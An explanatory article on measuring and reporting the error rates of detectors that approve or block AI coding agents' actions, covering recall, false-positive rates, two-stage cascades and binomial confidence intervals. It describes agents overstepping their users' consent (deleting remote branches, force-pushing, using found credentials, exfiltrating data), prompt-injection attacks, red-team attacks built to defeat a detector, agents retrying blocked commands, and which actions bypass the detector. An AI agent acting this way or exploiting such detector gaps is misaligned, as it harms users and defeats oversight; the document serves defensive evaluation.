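# Reporting a release decision for a harmful-action detector: recall, false-negative rate, Brier score and confidence intervals from few unsafe examples

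## What a harmful-action detector does and what its release report must answer

A harmful-action detector is a classifier that reads each action an AI agent proposes, such as a shell command or a data upload, and allows or blocks it before it runs. For now the agents are mostly coding agents, such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, in which a language model works on a software project by running commands, editing files and calling outside services. Some of those actions can destroy work or leak secrets. The older safeguard is human approval, and by default Claude Code still asks its user before it runs a command or changes a file. People tire of these prompts. Users accept 93% of them, according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's engineering post about the detector it built to take over the approvals. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*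 (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's counterpart for Codex, a separate agent called Auto-review that rules on any action reaching outside the sandbox, the isolated part of the machine where Codex may act freely.

An entry in Anthropic's internal incident log illustrates what a harmful-action detector has to catch. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a parallel line of work in a code repository, which can be stored on the user's own machine (a local branch) or on the team's shared server (a remote branch). The agent listed the remote branches, built a pattern to match the old ones and issued a command to delete them. The command was not malicious and fit the wording of the request, but the user may have meant only the local branches, and the deletion is irreversible. Anthropic lists this as an action that auto mode would block.

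If the user had typed "delete every remote branch older than a year", the same command would have been fine, so the detector cannot judge a command by its text alone. Claude Code's detector receives the user's messages along with the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that it cannot lead the detector to a bad decision.

### The four outcomes

An action is either harmful or harmless, and the detector either flags it or allows it, which makes four possible outcomes. The standard way to lay them out is a two-by-two table, the confusion matrix. Take an invented test set of 50 harmful and 10,000 harmless actions, and an invented detector:

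| | Harmful actions | Harmless actions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags | 42 (true positives) | 60 (false positives) | 102 |
| Detector allows | 8 (false negatives) | 9,940 (true negatives) | 9,948 |
| Total | 50 | 10,000 | 10,050 |

"Positive" here means harmful, because harm is what the detector looks for. The 50 harmful actions are the unsafe class. Nearly everything a release report needs to state about errors comes from these counts:

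- **Recall** is the share of harmful actions that the detector flags: 42 of 50, or 84%. Other fields use the names sensitivity, hit rate or true positive rate.
- **False-negative rate (FNR)** is the share of harmful actions that the detector lets through: 8 of 50, or 16%. It always equals 1 minus recall.
- **False-positive rate (FPR)** is the share of harmless actions that the detector flags: 60 of 10,000, or 0.6%.
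- **Precision** is the share of flagged actions that are in fact harmful: 42 of 102, or 41%.
- **Prevalence** is the share of all actions that are harmful: 50 of 10,050, or about 0.5%.

Recall and precision are easy to mix up because both have the same numerator, the 42 harmful actions that the detector flagged. To get recall, divide 42 by the number of harmful actions, and to get precision, divide it by the number of flagged actions.

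The prevalence in this table depends on how many harmful and harmless actions the test's builder chose to include, and precision changes with it. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) explains that, if the labels are correct, precision depends on prevalence but recall does not. If only one action in 10,000 is harmful in real use, a million actions include 100 harmful ones. The detector flags 84 of those, along with about 6,000 harmless actions, so precision drops from 41% to 1.4% with the same detector. Precision on a test set is therefore a poor guide to how often a block will be justified in real use.

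### Scores and thresholds

Many detectors do not produce a bare yes or no. They give each action a score, say between 0 and 1, and the developer picks a threshold: the detector flags every action that scores at or above it. (If the scores are meant as probabilities, the Brier score can grade them before anyone picks a threshold.) The table above might describe a threshold of 0.5. Here is the same invented detector at two other settings, with a detector that never flags anything for comparison:

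| Threshold | Harmful flagged (of 50) | Harmless flagged (of 10,000) | Recall | FPR | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 47 | 900 | 94% | 9% | 5% | 91.0% |
| 0.5 | 42 | 60 | 84% | 0.6% | 41% | 99.3% |
| 0.9 | 30 | 5 | 60% | 0.05% | 86% | 99.8% |
| Never flags | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | undefined | 99.5% |

Lowering the threshold catches more harmful actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Recall reported without its threshold, or without the false-positive rate (FPR) at that threshold, is close to meaningless, because any detector can reach 100% recall by blocking everything.

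Some detectors have no numeric threshold to set. Claude Code's detector starts with a fast filter that answers yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. A slower reasoning step then re-examines whatever the filter flagged. The wording of the instruction controls how readily the filter flags an action, as a threshold would in other detectors. Anthropic tuned the filter for high recall and accepted the extra false alarms, leaving the reasoning step to clear most of them.

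### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the last column, is the share of all actions that the detector classifies correctly. It is misleading on a test set with so few harmful actions, though most people would ask for it first. A detector that never flags anything is right about all 10,000 harmless actions and wrong about all 50 harmful ones, so its accuracy is 99.5%. The detector at threshold 0.5 stops 42 of the 50 harmful actions but has a lower accuracy, because it raises 60 false alarms, more than the 42 harmful actions it catches. The threshold of 0.9 has the highest accuracy in the table, so a developer who tuned for accuracy would choose it and let 20 of the 50 harmful actions through.

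When unsafe actions are rare, a detector can miss many of them and still have high accuracy. The same problem arose with tornado forecasts in 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of an experimental forecasting programme. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) reconstructs the counts. Of 2,803 forecasts, 28 correctly predicted a tornado, 72 were false alarms, 23 missed a tornado, and 2,680 correctly predicted none, so 96.6% were correct. Two months later, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. Finley's recall was 28 of 51, or 55%. That may have been good for 1884, but his overall accuracy doesn't help us judge.

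In *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had seven models predict whether an agent's present or later actions would break safety rules. Models with fairly high accuracy often had low recall on the risky cases, and some less accurate models had steadier recall than others. Accuracy can be left out of a release report without losing useful information.

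All of these figures also depend on the labels being correct. Suppose ten of the 10,000 "harmless" actions, or one in a thousand, are really harmful, and both the labeller and the detector missed them. True recall is then 42 of 60, or 70%, but the reported figure is 84%. More generally, Foody explains that measured performance comes out too high when label errors and classifier errors tend strongly to fall on the same cases. This matters when models do the labelling. For the test set in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026), GPT-6 wrote the cases and their labels, and Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled them blind and agreed on 99.9% of the labels. This agreement is good evidence against careless slips but weaker evidence against a blind spot that the two models share.

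### The release decision

A release decision applies to one named version of a detector at one threshold. The developer can release it, release it with restrictions, or hold it back until the detector or the evidence improves. Restrictions can limit who gets the detector, where they should run it, or which decisions they should leave to it.

Auto mode has been through several of these stages. It launched as a research preview for customers on one plan. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* recommended running it in isolated environments and warned that it might still allow some risky actions. In August 2026, Anthropic made it the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans but kept it opt-in for Enterprise and API customers, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which still advised people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.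 OpenAI instead deployed Auto-review among its own staff before offering it to users.

The detector's version matters because results quickly become outdated. Anthropic's August post compares Claude Code v2.1.205 with Codex v0.144.5, but according to a footnote, OpenAI had released a newer Auto-review the week before, which could change the results. The version also includes the underlying model, the prompt and the policy, which lists what to block. Both companies let customers edit the policy, and a customer who rewrites it is running a detector that nobody has measured. A detector moved to a new product may also be unmeasured there. In an October update to its post, Anthropic announced auto mode as the default in most Claude apps and noted that the published data was specifically for Claude Code.

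Whoever makes the decision needs the report to answer four questions.

**How much harm does the detector miss?** The report should answer with the false-negative rate (FNR) and the counts behind it. "8 of 50" is more useful than "16%" because the reader can also see how few examples the rate is based on. Anthropic's headline figure for auto mode, a 17% FNR on real overstepping by the agent, is based on 52 actions.

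**How sure is the estimate?** The invented test set has 50 harmful actions, so one more miss would lower recall from 84% to 82%. It has 10,000 harmless actions, so one more false alarm would raise the FPR by only 0.01 percentage points. The test therefore estimates the FPR much more precisely than recall, although the detector's main purpose is to catch harmful actions.

**How do blocks affect users?** This depends on both the FPR and what happens after a block. In Claude Code, the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way, so a false block usually means one retry. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands control back to the user. Even a low FPR adds up over a long session: at 0.6%, a session with 100 harmless actions has about a 45% chance of at least one false block, if the errors are independent. Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot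 of 10,000 Codex actions inside OpenAI, where 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to Auto-review, which denied 7. The agent continued by a safer route after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions. The snapshot shows how many interruptions a user would notice, but it doesn't give an FPR because it doesn't separate right denials from wrong ones. The denial rate also depends heavily on the denominator, since 7 denials are about 1% of the reviewed actions and 0.07% of all actions.

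**What was not tested?** Those 9,280 actions never reached the detector. OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation lists as a limit that the reviewer evaluates only requests to cross a boundary. Claude Code likewise allows file reads, and edits inside the project folder, without consulting its classifier. Recall measured by feeding cases straight to the detector does not cover harm from actions that bypass it, or kinds of harm missing from the test set.

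### Why unsafe examples are scarce

Anthropic has a very large volume of agent traffic but tested its detector on only 52 real harmful actions. It explains that each example requires the agent to attempt something dangerous in a real session, and someone to capture and label it. The 52 came from sessions where an employee refused the action or where it was flagged afterwards.

Both conditions greatly limit the number of examples. If one action in 10,000 is harmful (again an invented rate), it takes about half a million actions to produce 50 harmful ones. Then a person has to notice them. In a study that Anthropic reported in August 2026, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their permission prompts, and only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. If harmful actions were collected only through refusals at that rate, 50 examples would take about 3.7 million actions. Later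 review finds others, but a person or another classifier still has to recognise the harm. Harmful actions that nobody recognises stay in the logs as ordinary traffic, and a developer who samples that traffic for harmless test cases may include some of them, wrongly labelled as harmless.

Privacy further limits the supply of unsafe examples. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* uses 2,643 synthetic tool calls because real users' calls are private. OpenAI had access to its own employees' traffic but measured Auto-review's recall on synthetically augmented data, because internal traffic "undersamples the long tail" of dangerous scenarios (Trębacz et al.).

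Synthetic cases make up for the shortage of unsafe examples, but they may not resemble the harm an agent really attempts, and could be easier or harder to detect. When the AI safety company Apollo Research built attacks to defeat auto mode, the detector's miss rate on them fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened the detector. Anthropic described those attacks as more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, and cautioned against treating 7% as the miss rate on real traffic.

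## Recall and false-negative rate: which harmful actions are counted

Anthropic published four miss rates for auto mode in 2026: 17%, 5.7%, 11% and 7%. All four can be right, because each has a different denominator. The 17% is a share of 52 harmful actions that Claude actually attempted, and the 5.7% is a share of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data. The 11% comes from the August study with paid testers, in which auto mode blocked 937 of 1,053 planted commands. The 7% is a share of the attacks that Apollo Research built to defeat the detector. Anthropic changed the detector between March and August, which may account for some of the differences, but the 17% and the 5.7% describe the same version.

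To interpret a recall figure, the reader needs to know whether the developer counted actions, whole sessions or attacks in the denominator, whether the cases were real or synthetic, which kinds of harm they covered, and at which stage of the pipeline a flag counted as a detection.

### Auto mode's results from March 2026

Anthropic reported error rates for the fast filter alone (stage 1) and for the filter followed by the reasoning step (the full pipeline). The last row of this table is the ratio of the other two.

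| | FPR on 10,000 real tool calls | FNR on 52 real overeager actions | FNR on 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Full pipeline | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |
| Stage 2, on what stage 1 flagged | 4.7% | 11% | 4.0% |

The 10,000 tool calls came from Anthropic employees using Claude Code. "Overeager" is Anthropic's word for an agent that understands the user's goal but takes a step the user wouldn't have approved, such as using a credential it happened to find. Exfiltration means sending data somewhere it shouldn't go. The synthetic exfiltration attempts include posting sensitive data to a web server, pushing code to an untrusted repository and embedding credentials in a web address. Many of them use obfuscation.

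The full pipeline missed 17% of the overeager actions, a figure Anthropic calls "the honest number". That is three times its miss rate on exfiltration attempts. Difficulty judging consent may explain the difference. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, a user says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes), and the agent force-pushes, overwriting the branch's history. The classifier accepts the request as permission, although the user never mentioned force-pushing. Consent is rarely so hard to judge when an agent sends a password to an unknown server. A good score on exfiltration is therefore weak evidence about overeager actions.

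Pooling the two test sets would hide the difference between their miss rates. The detector missed 9 of 52 cases in one set and 57 of 1,000 in the other, which gives a pooled miss rate of 66 out of 1,052, or 6.3%. Because 95% of the pooled cases are synthetic exfiltration attempts, this rate mostly reflects misses on those attempts rather than on harmful actions in general.

### How the two stages combine

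Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it. At the reported rates, stage 1 would flag 934 of 1,000 overeager actions and let the other 66 through. Stage 2 sees only the 934. Since the full pipeline blocks 830, stage 2 must flag 830 of the 934, or 89%. The general rule for such a cascade is:

total recall = stage-1 recall × stage-2 recall on the harmful actions that stage 1 flagged

The probability that both stages flag a harmful action is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), where A is a flag from stage 1 and B is a flag from stage 2. For the exfiltration attempts, this is 98.2% × 96.0% = 94.3%.

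The second stage can only lower recall, because it never sees the actions that stage 1 let through, but it clears about 95% of the false alarms, which reduces the FPR from 8.5% to 0.4%. Of every 1,000 overeager actions, 170 get through. Stage 1 misses 66 of these, and stage 2 clears the other 104 after stage 1 has flagged them, so the reasoning step loses more harmful actions than the crude filter before it. A release report that gave only stage 1's 6.6% miss rate would understate the deployed rate of 17% by more than half.

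The second factor has to be measured on the harmful actions that stage 1 flagged. If a developer instead tests stage 2 separately on every harmful case and finds a recall of 84%, multiplying by 93.4% gives 78%. But if stage 2 would also miss every case that stage 1 missed, the true total is 84%, because stage 1 flags everything that stage 2 would catch. The two stages' misses are likely to overlap somewhat in auto mode, where both stages read the same prompt apart from the final instruction. Running every case through the whole pipeline and counting the blocked actions is safer. Even then, the total leaves out harmful actions that bypass the detector and never reach stage 1.

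### Percentages without counts

Anthropic gave percentages and sample sizes but no counts of misses. The 17% corresponds to 9 misses out of 52 (17.3%), since 8 would be 15.4% and 10 would be 19.2%. No whole number of misses out of 52 gives 6.6%, because 3 would be 5.8% and 4 would be 7.7%. A test set needs at least 61 cases to give a rate that rounds to 6.6%.

Anthropic may have averaged several runs over the same cases. With 52 cases, it would take at least seven runs to get a rate of 6.6%, which is 24 misses in 364 verdicts. It may also have weighted the cases or tested stage 1 on a larger set. Averaging would be sensible, because a detector built on a language model can judge the same case differently on different runs. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* (Gomes and McPeak) describes how Cursor, which makes a coding agent, reran its test cases to find those that its classifier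 sometimes allowed and sometimes blocked.

The explanation also affects the other figures. If the 6.6% is an average, the 17% may be one as well, and "9 of 52" is a good guess rather than a reported count. If the two rows came from different sets of cases, the 89% derived for stage 2 is wrong. Reporting "43 of 52 blocked, in one run" would have settled this. A release report should state the raw counts and the number of runs, especially because the interval around 9 of 52 is already wide.

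### Categories and units in OpenAI's figures

In April 2026, Trębacz and colleagues reported that OpenAI's Auto-review correctly denied 90.3% of synthetic overeagerness cases, which covered unintended data transfer, weakened security and irreversible operations. Although this is higher than Anthropic's 83%, it doesn't show that OpenAI's detector is better, because OpenAI used synthetic cases, Anthropic used real ones, and each company chose its own definition of overeager. OpenAI also gave no case counts, so outside readers can't tell how precise the 90.3% is.

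Recall for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material the agent reads, depends heavily on which kinds of attack are counted. The headline figure of 99.3% covers three: running the attacker's code on the machine, stealing secrets and uploading data to an outside service. According to a footnote, recall falls to 90.2% when OpenAI counts all the categories, including destructive deletions and data tampering. The false-negative rate is then 9.8%, fourteen times the 0.7% for the first three alone.

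Auto-review's recall on the categories left out of the headline figure was about 81% if they made up half of the cases, and about 63% if they made up a quarter. OpenAI didn't publish their actual share.

OpenAI explains the difference by saying that Auto-review allowed most of the missed cases because they weren't serious enough, and that OpenAI's researchers often agreed. This may well be right. If a detector lets an agent delete a scratch file under an attacker's instructions, the decision is arguably sound and the label is wrong. But a developer who looks for trivial cases only among the misses will raise recall whatever the detector's quality. In an invented example, a detector denies 902 of 1,000 attacks. If reviewers discard 60 of the 98 misses as trivial, recall rises to 902 of 940, or 96%. If they apply the same standard to the denied attacks and discard 300 of those too, recall is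 602 of 640, or 94%. The fair procedure is to decide what counts as serious before the test and have people apply that standard without seeing the detector's decisions.

OpenAI's remaining safety figure uses a different unit, the trajectory, which is the whole sequence of actions in a task. Auto-review scored 96.1% on the hard version of a test called MonitoringBench, where OpenAI counted a success if the detector would reject any action in the trajectory. *DreamGuard* (2026), a proposal for an agent guardrail, similarly defines its "safety rate" by counting an unsafe trajectory as caught if the guardrail intervenes at least once before the end. Under either definition, a trajectory can count as caught even if the flagged action isn't the harmful one.

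This rule is very generous on long trajectories. A detector that flagged 8.5% of actions at random would flag something in 97% of trajectories with 40 actions. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result. Its test used 102 small coding tasks in which a tool secretly deletes or overwrites a file, each paired with a "safe twin" that had the same request and command but a harmless tool. One guardrail model, TS-Guard, blocked at least one command in 86.8% of the 204 tasks. It must therefore have blocked something in at least 75 of the 102 dangerous tasks, which would be a trajectory-level recall of about 74% or more, but it blocked the command that did the damage in only 9 of those 102.

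Trajectory-level figures are still useful, since stopping an agent at any point before the harm may be enough. They need a false-positive rate that is also counted per trajectory, which *DreamGuard* defines. Without it, a detector could score well by flagging something in every trajectory.

### False-positive rate and precision

Anthropic tried a version of its classifier that received only the agent's tool calls, without the user's messages. It had the lowest false-negative rate of the versions tested, but Anthropic rejected it because it blocked actions that the user had plainly asked for. A report that gave only recall would have made it look like the best version.

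The FPR depends as much as recall does on which cases are chosen. Anthropic's 0.4% comes from ordinary traffic, where most calls are easy to clear. When Wu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Luna judge commands from the dialogue alone, it blocked 61.8% of the safe twins, which look exactly like dangerous tasks from the outside. Anthropic's 10,000 calls may also include the file reads and project edits that skip the classifier. If so, the FPR on the calls the classifier judges is higher than 0.4%.

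OpenAI's nearest equivalent is an approval rate of 99.1%, measured on requests that a user had approved. That would mean an FPR of 0.9% if users were always right to approve, which is doubtful because people click "approve" so readily.

Precision then translates the two rates into what a user sees. With prevalence written as p:

precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR)

If the prevalence of harmful actions is 0.1%, then 100 of every 100,000 actions are harmful, and the full pipeline flags 83 of them. It also flags 0.4% of the 99,900 harmless ones, about 400. Precision is 83 out of 483, or about 17%, so roughly five blocks in six are false alarms. (The miss rate is also 17%, by coincidence.) Stage 1 alone would flag 93 harmful actions and about 8,500 harmless ones, for a precision of 1.1%. Adding the second stage lets ten more harmful actions through but prevents about 8,100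 false blocks.

The 17% precision depends on an invented prevalence, and on recall and a false-positive rate measured on different populations, so a release report shouldn't present it as a measurement. Calculating precision for a few plausible prevalences is still useful. Low precision is tolerable in Claude Code, where the agent usually retries after a block. If a product stopped and asked a person each time, users would soon learn that most alarms are false.

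### Why a block rate is not recall

Cursor also calls its detector Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak report that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats in this mode are interrupted at least once. Their test data consist of 6,122 labelled rows from about 12 hours of internal sessions, plus synthetic cases in which the agent might read secrets or touch production data. They give no recall, FNR or FPR, although one would calculate these from labelled data of this kind.

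The 4% can't stand in for recall. A block rate mixes both kinds of flag:

block rate = p × recall + (1 − p) × FPR

If 0.1% of the reviewed actions are harmful, a detector could have a 4% block rate by catching all of them and falsely blocking 3.9% of the rest, or by blocking 4% of actions at random and missing 96% of the harm. The 4% also covers only some of the agent's actions. According to Cursor's *Auto-review Run Mode*, calls on an allowlist run immediately, calls that can be sandboxed run in a sandbox, and the classifier reviews the rest. Gomes and McPeak's figures are good evidence that the detector seldom bothers people, which was one of their aims, but how much harm it misses remains unknown.

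### Detector recall and prevented harm

A guard can block a harmful action without preventing the harm, as happened in one run that Zhao and colleagues recorded in a simulated household. An agent had to pour water from a kettle into a mug next to a live power strip. The guard, a model that predicts the consequences of each proposed action, blocked the pour and advised switching off the strip first. The agent tried, but the simulation didn't allow it, so the agent proposed pouring again. This time the guard estimated the risk at 0.45, below its threshold of 0.7, and allowed the pour. The run failed its safety check. Because the guard caught one of the two dangerous pours, its recall was 50% when counted by action and 100% when counted by trajectory, even though it didn't prevent the harm.

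Zhao and colleagues compared agents that had no such guard with agents that needed its clearance to act. On digital office tasks, the guard raised the safety score for all four agent models by between 3 and 10 points out of 100. On household tasks, the share of runs confirmed as both successful and safe rose from 20% to 33% with one model and fell with the other three, slightly with two and by 7 points with the third.

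They then tested whether the guard's predictions were responsible for the gains by reversing its verdicts, so that it blocked what it judged safe and allowed what it judged risky. With Qwen3.5-27B as the agent on the office tasks, the safety score was 76.8 without a guard, 85.1 with the normal guard and 90.1 with the reversed one. But with the reversed guard, the agent got almost nothing done, and its task-completion score fell from 82.4 to 13.7. A better safety score therefore does not prove that the detector recognises harm. Safety scores should be reported with task completion for the same reason that recall should be reported with the FPR.

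Better evidence about each action didn't solve the problem either. In another variant, Zhao and colleagues ran each proposed action in a separate copy of the environment and gave the guard the observed result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with ordinary predictions. Violations still occurred later in the runs.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) tested the same guardrail on single actions and on whole tasks. The best guardrail, based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview, classified 79.9% of 324 desktop actions correctly. Its recall on the unsafe actions was about 69%, calculated from the reported precision and F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall). It then supervised an agent on 45 full tasks. The agent completed the task but violated a safety condition in 17 runs without the guardrail and 15 with it. The guardrail turned one unsafe run into a safe one and halted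 another, but it also halted a run that had succeeded without it.

Part of the gap between 69% and 2 out of 17 comes from the source of the cases. The guardrail was right on 84% of the actions proposed by a model that was trying to produce unsafe ones, but on only 50% of those taken from runs of the 45 tasks. The single-action benchmark contained more of the model-proposed actions, which were easier to judge.

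Agents also retry blocked commands. In the test by Wu and colleagues, TS-Guard blocked the damaging command in 9 of the 102 dangerous tasks, but 96 tasks ended in harm. Those numbers add up to 105, so at least three tasks ended in harm even though the guardrail had blocked the damaging command, presumably because a later attempt succeeded. With no guardrail, only 73 tasks ended in harm. Wu and colleagues don't explain why TS-Guard made things worse. It blocked 39% of all commands, perhaps including those a cautious agent would have used to inspect the tool before running it.

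The opposite mistake is to credit the detector with preventing harm that the agent would have avoided by itself. In August, Anthropic reported that none of 720 prompt-injection attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running in auto mode. Without auto mode or permission prompts, the average success rate against its latest models was only 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 if the average covers the same three models. The result is good for users but provides very little evidence about the detector's recall, because the detector had almost nothing to stop.

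## Confidence intervals for recall from a few dozen unsafe examples

Auto mode missed 9 of 52 harmful actions, a false-negative rate (FNR) of 17%, but a second test on 52 other harmful actions of the same kind would probably give a different count. If the true rate were 9 in 52, about four in five such tests would produce between 6 and 12 misses, so Anthropic could easily have reported 12% or 23% for the same detector. A confidence interval accounts for this variation by giving a range of plausible true rates. Published results often lack one. *Classifier uncertainty* examines 24 classifiers from chemistry, biology and medicine, all tested on fewer than 500 cases, and only one of them came with confidence intervals.

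The usual model treats the n unsafe examples as independent draws from the population of harmful actions that the release report is about. The detector misses each one with the same unknown probability θ, the true false-negative rate. The number of misses X then follows the binomial distribution:

P(X = x) = C(n, x) × θ^x × (1 − θ)^(n − x)

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x cases out of n. All the interval formulas assume independent draws from the right population, and the arithmetic looks the same when that assumption is false.

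The intervals below are for the miss rate. Recall is 100% minus the miss rate, so a miss rate between 8% and 30% means a recall between 70% and 92%.

### Building the intervals

Write m for the observed miss rate, x/n, and z for 1.96, the number of standard errors that corresponds to 95% confidence.

The Wald interval is the one in most introductory textbooks. It assumes that the observed rate varies around the true one roughly like a normal distribution, and it estimates the size of that variation from the observed rate:

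m ± z × √(m(1 − m)/n)

For 9 misses in 52, the standard error is 5.2 percentage points, so the interval is 17.3% plus or minus 10.3 points.

The Wilson interval also uses the normal approximation, but with a different standard error. It tries out every candidate value of θ and keeps those within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, using the standard error that the candidate itself would produce. Take a candidate of 29%. If it were true, the standard error would be √(0.29 × 0.71/52), or 6.3 points. The observed 17.3% is then 1.86 standard errors away, so Wilson keeps the candidate. Wald measures the same distance with its 5.2 points, gets 2.2 standard errors and drops it. Solving for the candidates that are exactly 1.96 standard errors away gives Wilson's two ends:

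(m + z²/2n ± z × √(m(1 − m)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

In 1998, Agresti and Coull proposed a shortcut for calculating the interval by hand, which is to add two misses and two catches to the data and then use the Wald formula. For 11 misses in 56 unsafe examples, it gives 11.2% to 32.1%, very close to the Wilson interval.

The Clopper-Pearson interval, often called "exact", needs no normal approximation. Its upper end is the value of θ at which nine or fewer misses would have a probability of only 2.5%. Its lower end is the value at which nine or more misses would have a probability of 2.5%. No simple formula exists for either, but both are quantiles of the beta distribution, a family of distributions over the values from 0 to 1:

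lower end = 2.5% quantile of Beta(x, n − x + 1)

upper end = 97.5% quantile of Beta(x + 1, n − x)

With no misses at all, the lower end is 0.

The fourth method is Bayesian. It starts from a prior, a distribution that describes beliefs about θ before the test, and updates it with the data. If the prior is Beta(a, b), the updated distribution, called the posterior, is Beta(x + a, n − x + b), and the interval is the middle 95% of the posterior. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every miss rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), puts more weight near 0 and 100%. For 9 misses in 52, the Jeffreys posterior is Beta(9.5, 43.5). Its parameters are halfway between those of Beta(9, 44) and Beta(10, 43), which Clopper-Pearson uses for the two ends of its interval. *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2021) notes that the Jeffreys interval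 always lies inside the Clopper-Pearson interval.

Strictly, the Bayesian result is a "credible interval". Given the prior, θ has a 95% probability of lying inside it. By contrast, the procedure for a 95% confidence interval produces an interval that contains θ in 95% of repeated tests.

Here are all the methods applied to auto mode's 9 misses, and to an imagined test with 1 miss:

| Method | 9 misses in 52 | 1 miss in 52 |
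|---|---|---|
| Wald | 7.0% to 27.6% | −1.8% to 5.7% |
| Wilson | 9.4% to 29.7% | 0.3% to 10.1% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 8.2% to 30.3% | 0.05% to 10.3% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 9.4% to 29.8% | 0.5% to 10.1% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 8.9% to 29.2% | 0.2% to 8.6% |

With nine misses, the choice of interval method hardly matters. If the premise holds, auto mode misses between about 8% and 30% of overeager actions like these. The 57 misses in 1,000 synthetic exfiltration attempts give a Wilson interval of 4.4% to 7.3%. That is entirely below the interval for overeager actions, so chance is a poor explanation for the gap between the two miss rates. OpenAI's Auto-review missed 9.7% of the overeagerness cases in its own test. That rate is inside auto mode's interval, so the difference could be due to chance even if the two tests were comparable.

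With one miss, the methods give different intervals. Wald's lower end is below zero, which is impossible for a miss rate but harmless. Its upper end, 5.7%, is little more than half of what Wilson and Clopper-Pearson give, which is a worse problem because a release decision depends on the upper end.

### How often the intervals contain the true rate

At low miss rates, the Wald interval can exclude the true rate much more often than its 95% level implies. Suppose a detector's true miss rate is 6% and the test has 52 cases. The detector will have zero misses or one miss about 17% of the time. The Wald interval excludes the true rate in both cases, because it has no width at zero misses and ends at 5.7% with one miss. Its interval coverage, the share of repeated tests in which the interval contains the true rate, is therefore about 82% instead of 95%. At a true miss rate of 5%, the one-miss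 interval contains the true rate, and interval coverage rises to 93%.

Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, show that such jumps persist in large samples. At a true miss rate of 0.5%, the Wald interval's coverage climbs slowly to 94.5% at 591 cases, then drops to 79.2% at 592. The cause is the same as before. At 592 cases, the interval for a single miss ends just short of 0.5%, so it excludes the true rate in the roughly 15% of tests that have exactly one miss.

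The usual textbook rule is to avoid the Wald interval when the expected number of misses or catches is below 5, or below 10 in stricter versions. Auto mode's test, with 9 misses and 43 catches, seems to pass the looser rule, but the expected numbers depend on the true miss rate, which is unknown. Brown and colleagues prove that even when the rule is met and the sample is very large, the interval's coverage can fall to 87.5% under the rule of 5 and to 92.6% under the rule of 10.

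In *Position*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested the methods on simulated evaluations of language models. They drew 100 true success rates at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 test sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 cases), or 80,000 test sets in total. They then built intervals for every test set at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, and counted how many intervals contained the true rate. The results changed very little when they repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

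Wald intervals fell well short of their nominal 95% coverage in small samples and still reached only 92.5% at 100 cases. The bootstrap, which resamples the test cases thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the resulting rates, also fell short. It can't measure the uncertainty for a detector that missed nothing, because every resample also contains no misses. Wilson intervals and Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior came close to 95% coverage even in small samples. Clopper-Pearson intervals were wider and contained the true rate more than 95% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or the Bayesian interval.

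Their main simulation spreads the true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, whereas a detector that anyone considers releasing should have fairly high recall. They also tested a variant in which the success rates clustered around 83%, which happens to match auto mode's recall on overeager actions. The Bayesian intervals were too wide in small samples, because the uniform prior allows for rates that never occurred, but this problem faded quickly as the number of cases grew. With success rates fixed at 50%, 80% and 95%, the methods behaved much the same way.

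*Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) reports similar results for the Wald interval in a simulation aimed at recall. With 20 cases, the interval's average coverage was 85.1%.

There is little reason to use Wald for recall, since the SciPy library for Python can compute either a Wilson or a Clopper-Pearson interval in one line of code. The choice matters much less for the false-positive rate (FPR), which usually comes from thousands of harmless actions. If auto mode's 0.4% FPR comes from 40 false alarms in 10,000 calls, Wald gives 0.28% to 0.52% and Wilson gives 0.29% to 0.54%.

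### One-sided bounds

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% risk that the true miss rate lies above it and a 2.5% risk that it lies below. For a release decision, the first error matters much more, because nobody is harmed if a detector misses fewer actions than reported. The developer mainly needs an upper limit on the miss rate. A one-sided 95% bound gives only that limit, with the whole 5% risk above it.

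For 9 misses in 52 unsafe examples, the one-sided Clopper-Pearson upper bound is the miss rate θ at which nine or fewer misses would have a probability of 5%, instead of the 2.5% used for the two-sided interval. The developer can then state with 95% confidence that the miss rate is at most 28.3%, or equivalently that recall is at least 71.7%.

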